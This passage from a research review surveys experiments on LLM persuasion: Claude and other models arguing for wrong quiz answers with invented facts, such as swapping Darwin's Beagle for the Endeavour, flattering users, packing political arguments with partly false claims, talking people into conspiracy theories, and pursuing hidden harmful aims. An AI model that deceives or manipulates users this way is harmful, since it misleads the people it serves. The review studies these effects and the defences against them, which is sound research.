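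This conflicts less with the results of Jones and colleagues than it seems to. Their participants could learn from feedback that an advisor was always wrong, and then ignore it. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right about half the time, in no particular order, so people could learn from feedback to be careful with it, but they had to check each answer to know whether to reject it.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) also offered rewards for accuracy. Their first study recruited 1,242 Americans. Some took a ten-question quiz alone, and others discussed each question with either a paid human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders each won £10, twice the basic payment. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader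 to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

| | Accuracy when persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy more than human persuaders did when it argued for correct answers, and lowered it more when it argued for wrong ones. In a second study, which included questions on personal finance, DeepSeek v3 reduced accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8% when it argued for wrong answers.

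The first study also suggests that knowledge gives people some protection, since it was easier for Claude to correct people who didn't know an answer than to mislead people who did. Without a persuader, people would have got about 30% of the answers wrong, and Claude's truthful arguments corrected about two-fifths of these. Its false arguments turned about a fifth of the other 70% into wrong answers.

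Liu and colleagues did not test whether intelligence, need for cognition or any similar trait made people harder to persuade, and they suggest cognitive style as a topic for future research. But their results suggest that people varied by more than chance would explain. On average, people gave the wrong answer on 46% of the questions where Claude argued for it, with a standard deviation of 32 points between people. Each person faced only about five such questions, so chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 24 points. The additional variation must come from differences between the people or between their conversations.

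Unlike the students without feedback, these quiz takers seem to have become warier as they went on. Claude's success with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success with right answers did not clearly change. Its success also fell after a quiz taker had remained at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against. Many of the quiz questions were easy, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. People who already know the answer can recognize a lying persuader without outside feedback. They had few chances to do this with the questions Jones and colleagues used.

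### Willingness, ability and knowledge

These results are easier to reconcile if we separate three things people need in order to reject bad advice. They have to be willing to check it and able to reason about it correctly, and they may also have to know something about the subject.

Solving the sourdough problem takes a little reasoning and the willingness to do it. Somebody who stops to count backwards from day 10 will find that the jar is half full on day 9, even if they know nothing about baking. By contrast, in one conversation Liu and colleagues had Claude argue that Darwin did not sail on the *Beagle*. Claude told the quiz taker that Darwin's ship was the *Endeavour* and that the *Beagle* had belonged to Captain Cook. This story contains no logical error, so a person who enjoys thinking and is good at it could consider it for an hour without discovering that Claude had swapped the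 two ships. They would have to know the facts or look them up, and the quiz rules banned web searches.

We can write the chance that somebody catches a false answer as

P(catch) = P(check) × P(check succeeds)

Need for cognition should mainly affect whether people check advice, while intelligence and knowledge should mainly affect whether checking works. Suppose one person checks 40% of the advice they receive and another, who enjoys thinking more, checks 60%. If checking works 90% of the time, as it might for the sourdough problem, the first person catches 36% of false answers and the second catches 54%. If it works only 10% of the time, as it might for Darwin's ship, they catch 4% and 6%. These numbers are invented, but they show how need for cognition could matter a lot for some questions and hardly at all for others. An average over 30 varied questions, like the 3.9 points that Jones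 and colleagues found, could hide such differences.

In Shaw and Nave's experiment, intelligence was strongly related to rejecting wrong answers. This may be because reflection problems contain everything needed to solve them, so people who can do the reasoning can usually check the answer. Intelligence is unlikely to protect people as much when a chatbot gives false information about a medicine or a legal deadline.

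Explanations can also make a false answer easier or harder to catch. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that a deceptive explanation misled people about news headlines more than a false verdict without an explanation did. Higher cognitive reflection did not reliably protect them. But people found explanations less credible when the reasons did not logically support the conclusion. Careful readers can therefore look for faulty logic, although a deceptive LLM can avoid it by reasoning correctly from an invented fact.

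LLMs can easily invent facts. Jones and colleagues found false statements in 94% of the conversations in which an LLM argued for a wrong answer. They also found that LLMs succeeded more often when they flattered people, for example by praising their reasoning. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success. If it did, one reason could be that people who have just been told their reasoning is excellent are less willing to check it.

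## AI arguments about politics and conspiracy theories: how they work and whom they move

When LLMs argue about politics, they persuade people mainly by giving them facts, or statements that look like facts. They can produce far more of these in a few minutes than a human speaker can, so the skill at judging single claims that helps people with false headlines probably doesn't help them as much in a conversation. Researchers have now run very large experiments on political persuasion by LLMs, but mostly to find out what makes an LLM persuasive. There is much less evidence on which people resist.

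### Facts as the main method

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues, drawn from a list of 707, with one of 19 LLMs. In each conversation, the LLM received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The basic instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to use a technique from persuasion research, such as storytelling or moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values). One was to concentrate on facts and evidence.

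Instructing the LLM to use facts worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, 27% more than the 8.3 points from the basic instruction to be persuasive. The next-best instruction moved opinions 1.4 points more than the basic one, and moral reframing moved them less than the basic one.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation (for example, that a policy cost £2 billion last year). Comparing the eight instructions, they estimated that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38), or about 3 points for every ten claims. The instructions also changed other things about the conversations, so this estimate doesn't isolate the effect of adding claims.

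Telling an LLM to leave facts out is a more direct test. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) did this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. LLMs argued for one of the two main candidates, and some were told to avoid facts and evidence. The table shows how far apart the two sets of LLMs pushed people on a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates.

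| | LLMs could use facts | LLMs avoided facts |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1,530 people | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland, 2,118 people | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

Leaving out facts reduced the effect by more than half in Canada and by more than three-quarters in Poland. This effect is the gap between people who talked with LLMs arguing for opposite sides, so the effect of a single LLM would be roughly half as large.

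Factual claims also seem to explain why LLMs beat expert humans. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with elite debaters, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the LLMs wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited some LLMs to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. These LLMs did no better than coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7).

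Participants also rated the strength of these LLMs' arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower out of 100. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only about half as much. The restriction seems to have made the LLMs less persuasive mainly by reducing the amount of information they gave, although shorter and slower messages might be less persuasive for other reasons.

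The benefit of adding claims probably shrinks as they accumulate. Cutting 25 claims reduced the LLMs' persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per claim. That is little more than half the 2025 estimate, which came from conversations with 5.6 claims on average. If the whole loss came from the missing claims, each doubling of the number of claims would add about 2.6 points.

An LLM needs to know very little about people to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some LLMs information about the participant, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion, and trained others to use such details. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. In Poland, removing personalisation made no clear difference to candidate preference. But even an LLM that knows nothing about somebody beforehand can respond to what they write. In the 2025 experiments,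 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 2.9 and 3.6 points more persuasive, respectively, than 200-word messages by the same models. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation, but their conversations were shorter and their experiments much smaller.

### More claims than anybody can check

A typical conversation with a persuader in the debater experiments lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims leave the listener about 23 seconds for each.

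Even that overstates the time available to check each claim. Six or seven replies of 294 words come to about 1,900 words, or about eight minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. The other six minutes leave about ten seconds per claim, and the reader also has to write replies in that time. Nobody can look up a statistic, find out how it was calculated and consider what it omits in ten seconds.

Intelligence and knowledge make people more likely to succeed when they check a claim, but when an AI packs many claims into its argument, everyone checks a smaller share of them. This limits how much ability can help, in a way that doesn't apply to headlines.

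Suppose seven of the 37 claims are false, which matches the 19% that fact-checking found inaccurate in the 2025 experiments. A listener who picks five claims at random and checks them perfectly has a 33% chance of finding no false ones. For a quicker listener who checks ten, that chance falls to 9%, but on average this listener still misses five of the seven false claims. If the persuader had made only 12 claims, ten checks would have covered all but two.

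Careful listeners could do better than checking claims at random by testing the ones that sound least plausible. Once they found one false claim, they could distrust everything else the LLM told them.

Few people seem to have noticed the false claims. In the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between a persuader's false claims and the listener's sense of being lied to (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were as closely associated as true ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot, and about as closely with changes of opinion. These figures combine all participants, so a small group of sharp listeners could have noticed without changing them much.

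People did somewhat better in the experiments on questions with right answers, where LLMs were more persuasive when they argued for the truth. Knowing an answer beforehand seems to have helped them, but a voter who is told how many families a child benefit cap affects usually has no figure to check it against.

False claims also become more common as LLMs become more persuasive. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training.

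| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | about 1 | about 7 |

The falsehoods don't seem to have made the LLMs more persuasive. Telling one LLM to use invented information didn't make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, LLMs that made more false claims were also no more persuasive than LLMs that made as many claims in total but fewer false ones. Perhaps LLMs that make many claims run out of true ones and invent the rest.

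If so, spotting falsehoods would protect people less than we might expect. A listener who ignored every false claim would still hear the true ones, which were usually the majority, and an LLM can mislead by choosing which true claims to include. One of the policies in the debater experiments was raising the state pension age. An LLM arguing for this could give thirty accurate figures about the cost of pensions and never mention how many builders are too worn out to work at 67. Checking each figure would not reveal the omission. The listener would have to know enough about the subject to ask what was missing, or look for the other side.

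### Conspiracy theories

Many psychologists thought that people believe conspiracy theories to meet psychological needs or to keep their place in a group. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, explain that if believers at some level want to believe, they will ignore counterevidence and should be nearly impossible to persuade with facts.

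Each participant in the study named a conspiracy theory they believed, and an LLM argued against it with facts chosen to answer their reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still present two months later. Like the failed attempts to replicate Kahan's numeracy result, this result suggests that motivation is a weaker barrier to evidence than the theory of motivated reasoning implies. Some participants may have believed their conspiracy theory mainly because nobody had answered in detail the evidence that convinced them.

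This suggests that false beliefs can be corrected, but it doesn't show that people can tell true arguments from false ones. Costello and colleagues later found in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) that LLMs can also talk people into conspiracy theories. Someone who is persuaded by detailed evidence will benefit if the evidence is real, and may be worse off if the LLM made it up.

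Actively open-minded thinking could therefore help or harm the same person, depending on who instructs the LLM. Suppose that, on a 100-point scale of belief, open-minded people drop 20 points when an LLM argues against a false theory and rise 10 when it argues for one, while other people drop 10 and rise 10. The open-minded people would be better protected overall. But an experiment that only promoted conspiracy theories would show no difference between the groups, and one that only debunked them would show open-minded people to be easier to persuade.

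### Whom the LLMs moved

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics of participants changed how much more persuasive the LLMs were than human persuaders. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, the results for two characteristics remained statistically significant.

The LLMs' lead varied with participants' starting opinions and their knowledge of the issue. It was 8.7 points among people relatively opposed to the policy and 3.7 points among people relatively favorable to it, who had less room to become more favorable. It was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among people who knew more.

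The LLMs' lead is their effect minus the human persuaders' effect, and several different patterns could make it shrink. A smaller lead among more knowledgeable people therefore doesn't by itself show that knowledge protects them from LLMs. Each row of the next table uses invented effects that produce the real leads of 7.0 points among less knowledgeable people and 5.4 points among more knowledgeable people.

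| What knowledge does | LLM, less knowledgeable listener | LLM, more knowledgeable listener | Human, less knowledgeable listener | Human, more knowledgeable listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects against both persuaders | 15.0 | 11.4 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Makes no difference with LLMs | 13.0 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Makes people easier for LLMs to persuade | 12.5 | 13.5 | 5.5 | 8.1 |

The first row seems the most plausible. If LLMs persuade people by telling them things they didn't know, someone who already knows a lot has less to learn. Earlier research on elections supports this, since voters are easier to persuade with information about candidates they know less about. But the protection is limited, because a knowledgeable person still moves 11.4 points, more than a less knowledgeable person moves after talking with a human.

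The results for the other 12 characteristics leave the same question open. The experiments could detect a difference of 1.6 points for knowledge, so they would probably have detected a much larger effect of another characteristic on the lead, unless the researchers measured that characteristic poorly. But if people with some trait moved 4 points less than others whether they talked with an LLM or a human, the trait would protect them considerably without changing the lead. Because the experiments included a control group, researchers could test the LLMs' whole effect directly without new participants, by comparing people who talked with an LLM to the control group at each level of a trait.

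The LLMs' lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of 49 overlapping subgroups, which the researchers defined by demographic, political and psychological characteristics. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with an LLM, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with different kinds of human persuader. However, people who failed a test of whether they were engaging with the task could not take part, so the results don't cover the least attentive people.

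Lin and colleagues used a causal forest to look for differences in how much the LLMs moved different people. This algorithm repeatedly divides people into groups, searching for the divisions where the effect differs most. They gave it about 20 characteristics in each country, including education, income, age and interest in politics. In Canada, the most important characteristic was trust in AI, and people who trusted AI more were moved more. In Poland, it was age, and older people were moved less.

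The result for trust fits Shaw and Nave's finding that people who trusted AI were much more likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers. But Lin and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and the results differed between the two countries, so neither result is firm. Algorithms of this kind can also favor characteristics with many possible values, such as age, over those with a few categories, such as education, so the fact that education did not come first in either country is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. The characteristics did not include a score on a reasoning test.

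Participants in these election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but their views still shifted, as Nature Asia (2025) reports. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labeling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive either. A warning gives a clever person an advantage only if they can act on it, such as by checking the claims.

The topic seems to matter more than any of these personal characteristics. Before the 2024 American presidential election, LLMs arguing for Kamala Harris and for Donald Trump pushed voters only 2.9 points apart. Lin and colleagues also had LLMs argue for and against a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and these pushed opinions 22.7 points apart among 193 people without extreme views on it. Voters had heard about Trump for years, whereas many probably knew little about the ballot measure.

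Even people with firm opinions on the ballot measure shifted their views. Strong opponents became 14.8 points more favorable than a control group, and strong supporters became 5.6 points less favorable. The first estimate is imprecise (6.0 to 23.7) because only 99 people were strong opponents. Still, the contrast with the presidential election suggests that a well-informed person might be hard to persuade on subjects they follow and easy to persuade on others, a difference that a general measure of sophistication would not capture.

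Personalisation offers only indirect evidence about individual differences, and it is easy to read too much into it. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the small benefit of personalisation supports theories in which people respond in much the same way to the same messages. If different arguments moved different people, an LLM that knew something about each person should be much more persuasive when it chose arguments to suit them.

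This reasoning applies to differences in which arguments work on people, not to differences in how far people move. Suppose every argument moves numerate people half as far as other people. The same argument would then be best for both groups, so an LLM would gain nothing by knowing who was numerate, even though numeracy would halve the LLM's effect. The small gain from personalisation could also mean that LLMs were not yet good at using what they knew about people.

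Pooling earlier experiments doesn't help much to show whether sophistication protects people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found seven studies that compared LLMs with human persuaders, most of them using older models than the debater experiments did. Overall, LLMs and humans were about equally persuasive. The researchers recorded whether each study sampled the general population or educated people, but they tested only the model, the type of conversation and the subject as explanations for differing results. Seven studies would be too few to learn much about education anyway, because those with educated participants would differ from the others in many other ways.

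### Why adjusting for education does not test it

Reports of these experiments often mention education in a way that seems to settle whether it protects people from persuasion. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had LLMs ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, which required giving a name and email address. Talking with an LLM raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second, compared with a control group. These results held when the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education and income.

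This means only that the average effect stayed the same. The adjusted regression includes education but leaves out the interaction term that would let the LLM's effect differ between people with more and less education, so it can't show whether LLMs persuaded educated people as much as everybody else.

The table gives three invented cases in which half of the participants have a degree. It shows the increase in signing caused by the LLM, in percentage points.

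| | No degree | Degree | Average effect, adjusted for education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education makes no difference | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Education protects people | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| Education makes people easier to persuade | 10 | 30 | 20 |

The adjusted result is 20 points in every case. In the second case, an LLM is seven times as effective with people who have no degree as with people who have one, and the researchers could still truthfully report that their result was robust to adjustment for education.

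Researchers have good reason to adjust for education, because doing so corrects small chance differences between the groups and makes the estimate more precise. To test whether education protects people, they would also have to include an interaction between education and exposure to the AI's arguments, and report its size with a margin of error.

### From opinions to actions

The petition experiments also suggest that people whose opinions are hard to change may still be easy to persuade to sign a petition, or the reverse. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of LLM and instruction. How much a combination changed opinions was almost unrelated to how many people it got to sign (a correlation of 0.05).

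The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to collect signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing increased mostly among those who did. An LLM talking to a supporter of nuclear disarmament only has to get her to open the web page and complete the form. Her numeracy and knowledge of the subject may do little to protect her, because she already agrees with the conclusion and has no reason to look for a flaw.

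The researchers did not design these experiments to test this idea about ability, but it fits the prediction from research on identity-protective cognition that people will be least careful with messages from their own side. It also means that researchers who measure only opinions could conclude that knowledgeable people are well protected and miss the actions an LLM could persuade them to take.

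### What remains months later

Part of an LLM's persuasive effect can last for months, though people may give in during a fast conversation and change back when they have had time to think. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from the debater experiments, typically ten months after their conversations, and from a later experiment with professional canvassers, typically five months after. The LLMs' effect was much smaller than at first but still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect was not detectable.

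The LLMs had also persuaded people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. When people received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the LLMs kept at least as large a share of their initial effect as the human persuaders did, although shares are hard to compare when the remaining human effect is too small to detect. The researchers might have expected the LLMs' effects to fade faster, because the elaboration likelihood model predicts that opinions last longer when people have thought carefully about the arguments, and long, fast messages may leave little time for that.

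One explanation is that people thought about what the LLMs told them, at least enough to remember some of it. In that case, people who enjoy effortful thinking could be harder to persuade at first but keep a new opinion longer once they accept it. An experiment that measured opinions only at the end of the conversation would then make them look better protected than they are.

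## What happens when people are made to think harder

Reflective people are better than others at spotting false headlines, but reflection may not be the reason. They also tend to be better with numbers, and they may know more, have more schooling, follow different news and vote differently. They may also use AI differently. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less often. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

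Anybody can gain protection by slowing down if stopping to think is what protects people, but an uninformed person who slows down may still reach the wrong answer if the protection comes from knowledge.

Researchers can test whether thinking harder protects people by randomly choosing who gets time to think or a warning about a persuader. They can also randomly assign feedback on an advisor's errors or payment for right answers, both of which seem to have helped in the experiments on AI advice.

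### Time to think

In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) showed 16 political headlines, half of them true, to each of 1,012 people from Mechanical Turk. About 600 of them judged the accuracy of each headline twice. They first had seven seconds to answer while remembering a pattern of five dots. Then they saw the headline again and answered with no time limit. The other 400 or so judged each headline once, with no time limit.

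After thinking, people were less likely to accept false headlines but about as likely to accept true ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart. The estimates imply that the odds of accepting a false headline fell by about a third. If 30% of people accepted a false headline at first, about 23% would accept it after thinking.

People favored headlines that suited their party to the same degree in their quick and considered answers, so thinking longer didn't make them more partisan. If people mainly used reasoning to defend their side, as Kahan's thesis suggests, this bias should have been larger in the considered answers. People who answered once at their own pace were also more likely than those giving hurried answers to accept true headlines that favored the other party.

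The experiment shows that too little thought does harm, but it doesn't show that extra thought helps. People who reconsidered a hurried answer were no more discerning overall than people who answered once at their own pace. In a separate test, in which 623 people judged non-political headlines, those who reconsidered were slightly less discerning, perhaps because they stuck to some of their hasty answers.

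Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, ran a similar test without the dots. They gave 760 Americans 32 headlines to judge and paid them 5p for each correct answer. Half were limited to six seconds per headline. The time limit lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6% and discernment by 0.26 in *d′* (0.18 to 0.34). It did not make people more inclined to answer "true" or "false".

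Having time to think therefore helps, but it doesn't seem to explain all of reflective people's advantage. In the 2022 experiment, people two standard deviations apart in reflection differed by 0.30 in discernment, and almost as much under the time limit. Bago and colleagues found that reflective people had an advantage even in rushed answers, though it was larger when they had time to think. Reflective people may know more about the news, or six seconds may be enough for them to notice that something is wrong.

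Results on conspiracy theories are less consistent. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2022) concluded in *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?* that encouraging people to deliberate can help counter new conspiracy theories, but it did not help people with an intermediate tendency to believe in conspiracies. Bago and colleagues also warned that participants in earlier experiments may have guessed what the researchers wanted to find. A research review on the website Brewminate reports that Večkalov and colleagues failed to replicate an earlier finding that a lack of analytic thinking leads people to believe conspiracy theories.

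Reminding people to think about accuracy has a small effect at best. In one well-known experiment, people who first judged the accuracy of a single headline became better at choosing which COVID-19 headlines to share. *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* reports a replication with 701 people that found no effect. After adding another 882 people, the researchers found a small effect of 0.14 standard deviations. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A 'Nudge' May Not Be Enough to Counter Fake News Online*, this was about half the original effect.

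### Warnings about the persuader

None of those experiments included a persuader who could answer back. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk with an LLM that tried to change their political views. One experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to discuss housing, and the other used xAI's Grok 4.5 to discuss one of 15 issues, such as the death penalty. Some participants first read a short warning that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate", and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

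The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (37% to 59%), but this figure is less certain than its range suggests. On a 100-point scale, the reduction was 2.1 points (0.7 to 3.4), about a quarter of the average change of 8.4 points among people who saw no warning. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the 8.4-point average is very imprecise (0.5 to 16.3). The study also had no group without a persuader, so some of the 8.4 points may be change that would have happened anyway. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the true persuasive effect than either percentage suggests.

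In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the LLM would argue for. This made no detectable difference. Knowing that an LLM might be trying to persuade them seems to have been enough to make people resist.

Earlier experiments on disclosure mostly told people that a message came from an AI, which doesn't tell them why it is making a particular argument. This kind of disclosure makes little difference to how persuasive the message is. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which an LLM reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points, whether people thought they were talking with an AI or with an "expert".

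Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning reduced acceptance of true and false claims alike. They chose issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, so there was no right answer for people to move towards. They suggest the warning was at least partly targeted, because it did not significantly reduce trust in AI (which fell by 0.8 points out of 100, with an interval from a 2.4-point fall to a 0.7-point rise). But someone can keep their general trust in AI and still reject everything an LLM tells them in one conversation, including the true parts.

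*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of warning people about a truthful LLM. Each of the 2,144 American participants held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that every job an immigrant takes means one less for a citizen. GPT-4.1, instructed not to invent evidence, then argued for the economists' view in a three-round conversation.

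Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no information about bias, and a quarter read a general notice that AI systems are not perfectly neutral. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Half of this group received a stronger version of the warning, which added facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

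| | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 1.20 | |
| Lighter warning of bias towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| Stronger warning of bias towards the other party | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

The general notice had no detectable effect. It described LLMs as designed to be balanced, which may have reassured people, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning raised the possibility of manipulation.

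The stronger warning reduced the share of people who completely gave up their mistaken belief from 34% to 22%. It also reduced trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and willingness to let AI challenge their opinions again by 0.20. The loss of trust was small and may not conflict with Orchinik and Rand's result. If trust ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points out of 100, for example, the loss would be 2.5 points, close to the largest fall within their interval.

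The warning had a somewhat larger effect on Democrats than on Republicans, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). DiGiuseppe and Robison also found no clear difference in its effect by strength of partisanship, prior trust in AI or how much people thought they knew about the topic.

People who read the stronger warning wrote more in their conversations and argued more, but they were not more dismissive. They put in more effort but learned less, the opposite of what happened when Bago and colleagues gave people time to think about headlines. This is perhaps because the headline experiment gave people time without suggesting an answer, while the bias warning gave them a reason to look for flaws.

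Some of this resistance was hard to justify even if people believed the warning. For example, a Republican who supports rent control might read that ChatGPT leans left and then see it argue against rent control. An argument that goes against a speaker's supposed bias should be more convincing. But the warnings still reduced persuasion when DiGiuseppe and Robison accounted for whether the mistaken belief matched the person's party. This looks more like general suspicion than careful use of information about bias.

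### More discerning or only more suspicious

A warning that halves all persuasion can do more harm than good. Suppose an LLM raises belief by 12 points when it argues for a true claim and by 8 points when it argues for a false one. With the warning, these effects fall to 6 and 4 points. People believe fewer falsehoods, but the gap between the two effects shrinks from 4 points to 2, so people are less discerning than they would be without the warning.

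Whether they are better off depends on how often the LLM argues for something false. If *h* is the share of conversations in which it does, and a point of true belief gained is worth as much as a point of false belief avoided, the average benefit of a conversation without the warning is

12(1 − *h*) − 8*h*

The warning halves this number, whatever *h* is.

| Share of conversations that argue for something false | Average benefit without the warning | Average benefit with the warning |
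|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 points | 5 points |
| 60% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 90% | −6 points | −3 points |

The warning helps only if more than 60% of the conversations argue for something false. A warning that halved the effect of false arguments without changing the effect of true ones would help no matter how common the false ones were.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested how a lesson affects people's responses to helpful and harmful persuasion. One group took a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which they played the part of an LLM in training, for example by predicting the next word. The control group watched a video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no particular cause, and one recommended a hotel.

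The tutorial reduced the odds that people did what the chatbot wanted by 42%, and compliance was lower with all three chatbots. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this suggests general resistance. There was a hint of discernment among people who agreed to pay, since those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than the control group did ($72 compared with $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 compared with $61). But these groups were small and self-selected, and no real money was involved.

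People with more education were about as likely to comply as people with less (the odds ratio was 1.02 for each extra level of education, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.25). This doesn't settle whether education protects people against persuasion, because every participant met a persuader and some would have given to charity anyway.

The largest reduction in persuasion came from pointing out manipulation as it happened. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from an LLM with a hidden harmful aim, such as steering them towards risky investments. For about half of them, the chat window marked manipulative replies and explained the tactics. This group's beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the LLM's aim, compared with 15.3 points for the others.

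But every participant talked with a harmful LLM, so the experiment can't show whether the same labels would make people reject good advice. The labels were also unusually reliable because they came from the LLM's own plan for each reply. When Smith and colleagues had another LLM look for manipulation in the text alone, it hardly agreed with human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. A real warning system might therefore mark many honest replies as manipulative.

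The best evidence that a lesson can improve discernment comes from a study in which people rated claims rather than conversing with an AI. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, taught people common tactics of misinformation, such as appeals to fear, and reminded them that a persuasive style doesn't make a claim false. They divided 749 participants among this lesson, three partial versions or alternatives, and a control group. Participants then rated true claims and false ones written by AI on a scale from 1 to 7.

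The lesson barely changed belief in true claims. The gap between ratings of true and false claims grew by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. It grew by 0.42 points (0.03 to 0.80) for claims on unfamiliar topics, but by only 0.04 for familiar ones. A reminder to consider accuracy had no clear effect on either. People who know little about a topic may benefit from learning which tactics to look for, because they have few facts to check a claim against. But 15% of people dropped out of the groups that studied the tactics, compared with 8% in the other groups, so those who stayed may have been more motivated.

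### Comparing interventions with differences between people

The next table sets some of these effects beside the trait differences from earlier experiments.

| | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Six-second limit | Discernment of headlines, in *d′* | −0.26 |
| Reflection, two standard deviations higher | Discernment of headlines, in *d′* | +0.30 |
| Lesson on misinformation tactics | Discernment of claims, in standard deviations | +0.15, not significant |
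| Reflection, two standard deviations higher | Discernment of headlines, in standard deviations | about +0.44 to +0.54 |
| Tutorial on how LLMs work | Odds of doing what a chatbot wanted | 42% lower |
| Fluid intelligence, one standard deviation higher | Odds of following a chatbot's wrong answer | 77% lower |
| Warning that LLMs can persuade | Change in political opinions | 48% smaller |
| Need for cognition, one standard deviation higher | Switching to an advisor's answer | 3.9 percentage points less likely |

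Only the first two rows come from the same experiment and use the same measure. They suggest that hurrying readers reduces their discernment by almost as much as the gap between people who clearly differ in reflectiveness. The next two rows can be roughly compared. Their trait figures come from Pennycook and Rand's correlations of 0.22 and 0.27 between reflection and discernment, which imply a difference about three times as large as the lesson's effect.

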